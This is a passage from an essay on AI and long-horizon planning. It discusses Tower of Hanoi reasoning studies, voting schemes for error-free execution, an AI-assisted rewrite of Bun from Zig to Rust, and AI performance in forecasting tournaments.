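*The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper from Apple, reported that language models designed for reasoning could solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with a few disks but failed with more. Critics replied that writing out thousands of moves exceeds the amount of text a model can produce, and that the same models could write a short program to solve the puzzle. Both sides had a point. A model can know the method and still be unable to work through every move itself, but a user who only wants the answer can get it from the program.

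*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that language models completed a task of 1,048,575 moves without a single error. By contrast, according to the paper, a model working alone will almost certainly fail if the task is long enough. With a 99 percent chance of getting each move right, it would complete all the moves about once in 10^4577 attempts.

They gave each move to a separate agent, which didn't have to keep track of the others. For each move they collected answers until one had a fixed number of votes, k, more than any other. They also threw out responses that showed signs of confusion. If each vote is independently right with probability p, and all the wrong votes agree, the right move wins with probability

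1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 0.99 and a required lead of three votes, the chance of completing all the moves is about 34 percent. A lead of four raises it to about 99 percent and requires slightly more than four votes per move.

Voting depends heavily on the votes being independent. If the model usually chooses the wrong move for a particular arrangement of disks, collecting more votes makes that move more likely to win. Similarly, having ten nurses check a hospital crate helps little if they all rely on the same wrong label.

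The million-step result is good evidence that errors don't have to accumulate until a long plan fails. The experiment tested error-free execution and achieved it by correcting slips before they took effect. In this respect, the result supports the third position.

The Tower of Hanoi hardly tests foresight, because every arrangement of disks is visible and every move has exactly one result. *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025), which uses the same puzzle, lists only three kinds of invalid move: taking a disk from under another, putting a larger disk on a smaller one, and putting a disk back where it was. That list was complete before anyone began. The planners in Montreal had no complete list of what could go wrong, and for a long time they overlooked the birthing-room doors.

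The puzzle is also small by the standards of state explosion. Each of the twenty disks is on one of three pegs, so there are 3^20 states, or about 3.5 billion. A computer that checked a billion states a second could check them all in 3.5 seconds. A plan with a million steps can therefore be far easier to check than a plan for a hospital move with 200 components.

### Checking and rewriting programs

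Automated verification comes closer to testing foresight, because systems such as Specula can find bugs before they harm anyone. This supports the second position for programs whose code a computer can read. Someone still has to specify what counts as a failure, and the defects in Vero's requirements show that this is easy to get wrong.

One very large programming project relied mainly on correcting errors. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, and wrote it in the programming language Zig. By 2026 it had 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes his estimate that a small team would need a full year to rewrite it in another language. Sumner reported that he had moved it to Rust in 11 days, using an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for much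 of the work.

The project began with two major advantages. The old program already did what the new one had to do, so nobody had to write a specification from scratch. Bun also had a large set of automatic tests, which could show within minutes whether translated code behaved differently from the original. freek.dev's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* calls the rewrite "mechanical" and "test-suite-driven". In May, devtake's *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust* reported that the new version passed 99.8 percent of the tests after six days. At that point Sumner still thought there was a very high chance that he would throw the new version away.

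According to Willison (2026), Sumner also used trial runs and had critics look for faults in the translated code. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has run on the Rust version since 17 June, and Sumner wrote that "barely anyone noticed". Willison checked his own copy of Claude Code and found signs that it contained the new version.

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and that he works there, so the account comes from an interested party. A few quiet weeks also don't rule out rare bugs, which may appear only under conditions few users have met.

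If the account is accurate, it is fairly strong evidence that an AI can make a very large change quickly when it gets fast and accurate feedback, but much weaker evidence about plans that lack such feedback. The tests record years of earlier failures, many of which people discovered only when something broke. A hospital would have a comparable record only if it had already moved the same patients into the same building many times and recorded everything that went wrong.

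The choice of Rust also involved some foresight. Bun had had memory errors for years, and Rust's compiler rejects many programs that could make such errors. Sumner moved to a language in which a computer can rule out most of them, so he didn't need to predict where the next one would occur. A hospital can similarly make its wards independent so that each is easier to check.

### Forecasting tournaments

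Plans that involve people depend on events that no planner controls, such as strikes, elections and new regulations. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly those working in teams with simple automated tools. It argues that such events involve a great deal of chance and that the best human forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. If so, AI planners would be about as limited as human planners in foreseeing these events.

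The evidence changed quickly during 2026. In February, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting contests, said that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI but projected that AI would overtake them by the middle of 2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its test, ForecastBench. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that this means the two were "statistically indistinguishable", so any difference was too small for the test to detect.

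On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AIs came second and fifth, out of hundreds of entrants. The winner's lead could have been large or very small, and luck plays a part in any single contest. *Telling the Future*, whose writer has worked with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches and doesn't treat them as settling whether AI is equal to the best human forecasters.

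Betting results are even harder to interpret. The AI company FutureSearch had made 6 percent since June on $100,000 it used to bet on future events. A developer at Preseen had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. But that was the sixth-best return in the betting market's history, and among so many gamblers, a few will do extraordinarily well by luck.

The prediction in *AI as Normal Technology* has held so far, since being level with the best people, or slightly ahead of them in one contest, isn't meaningfully outperforming them. But the results would look the same if AI were passing the human level on its way to becoming much better. *Telling the Future* gives some reason to expect further improvement, because AI forecasters still have faults that look easy to fix, such as being unable to read certain web pages. If they are still level with people after several more years of progress,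 that will be much better evidence that both face a common limit.

The top human forecasters already use AI to find information, which also complicates comparing them with AI systems. AI's main advantage here seems to be speed. In half an hour, an AI can do research that would take a person a week, and for one question Preseen's system read election results in Amharic. This helps a planner find published facts they would otherwise overlook, but not facts that nobody has written down.

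AI companies can also test a forecaster on past events by giving it only the information available at the time. This provides a lot of practice, but testers can easily include later information by mistake. *AI as Normal Technology* describes Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in hospital patients. The tool seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors often do because they suspect sepsis. Contests about events that haven't happened yet avoid this problem.

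But most tournament questions are about whether something will happen, while a planner needs to know what will happen if it takes a certain step. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such conditional questions about a year earlier and found that it did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts there thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions and expected it to improve gradually.

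Even a correct answer to a conditional question can mislead a planner. Suppose hospitals call in extra porters mainly when they expect trouble. A forecaster asked whether a move will run late if the hospital calls in extra porters may correctly answer that it probably will. But the planner needs to know whether the porters would make the move faster, and answering that requires understanding causes as well as patterns.
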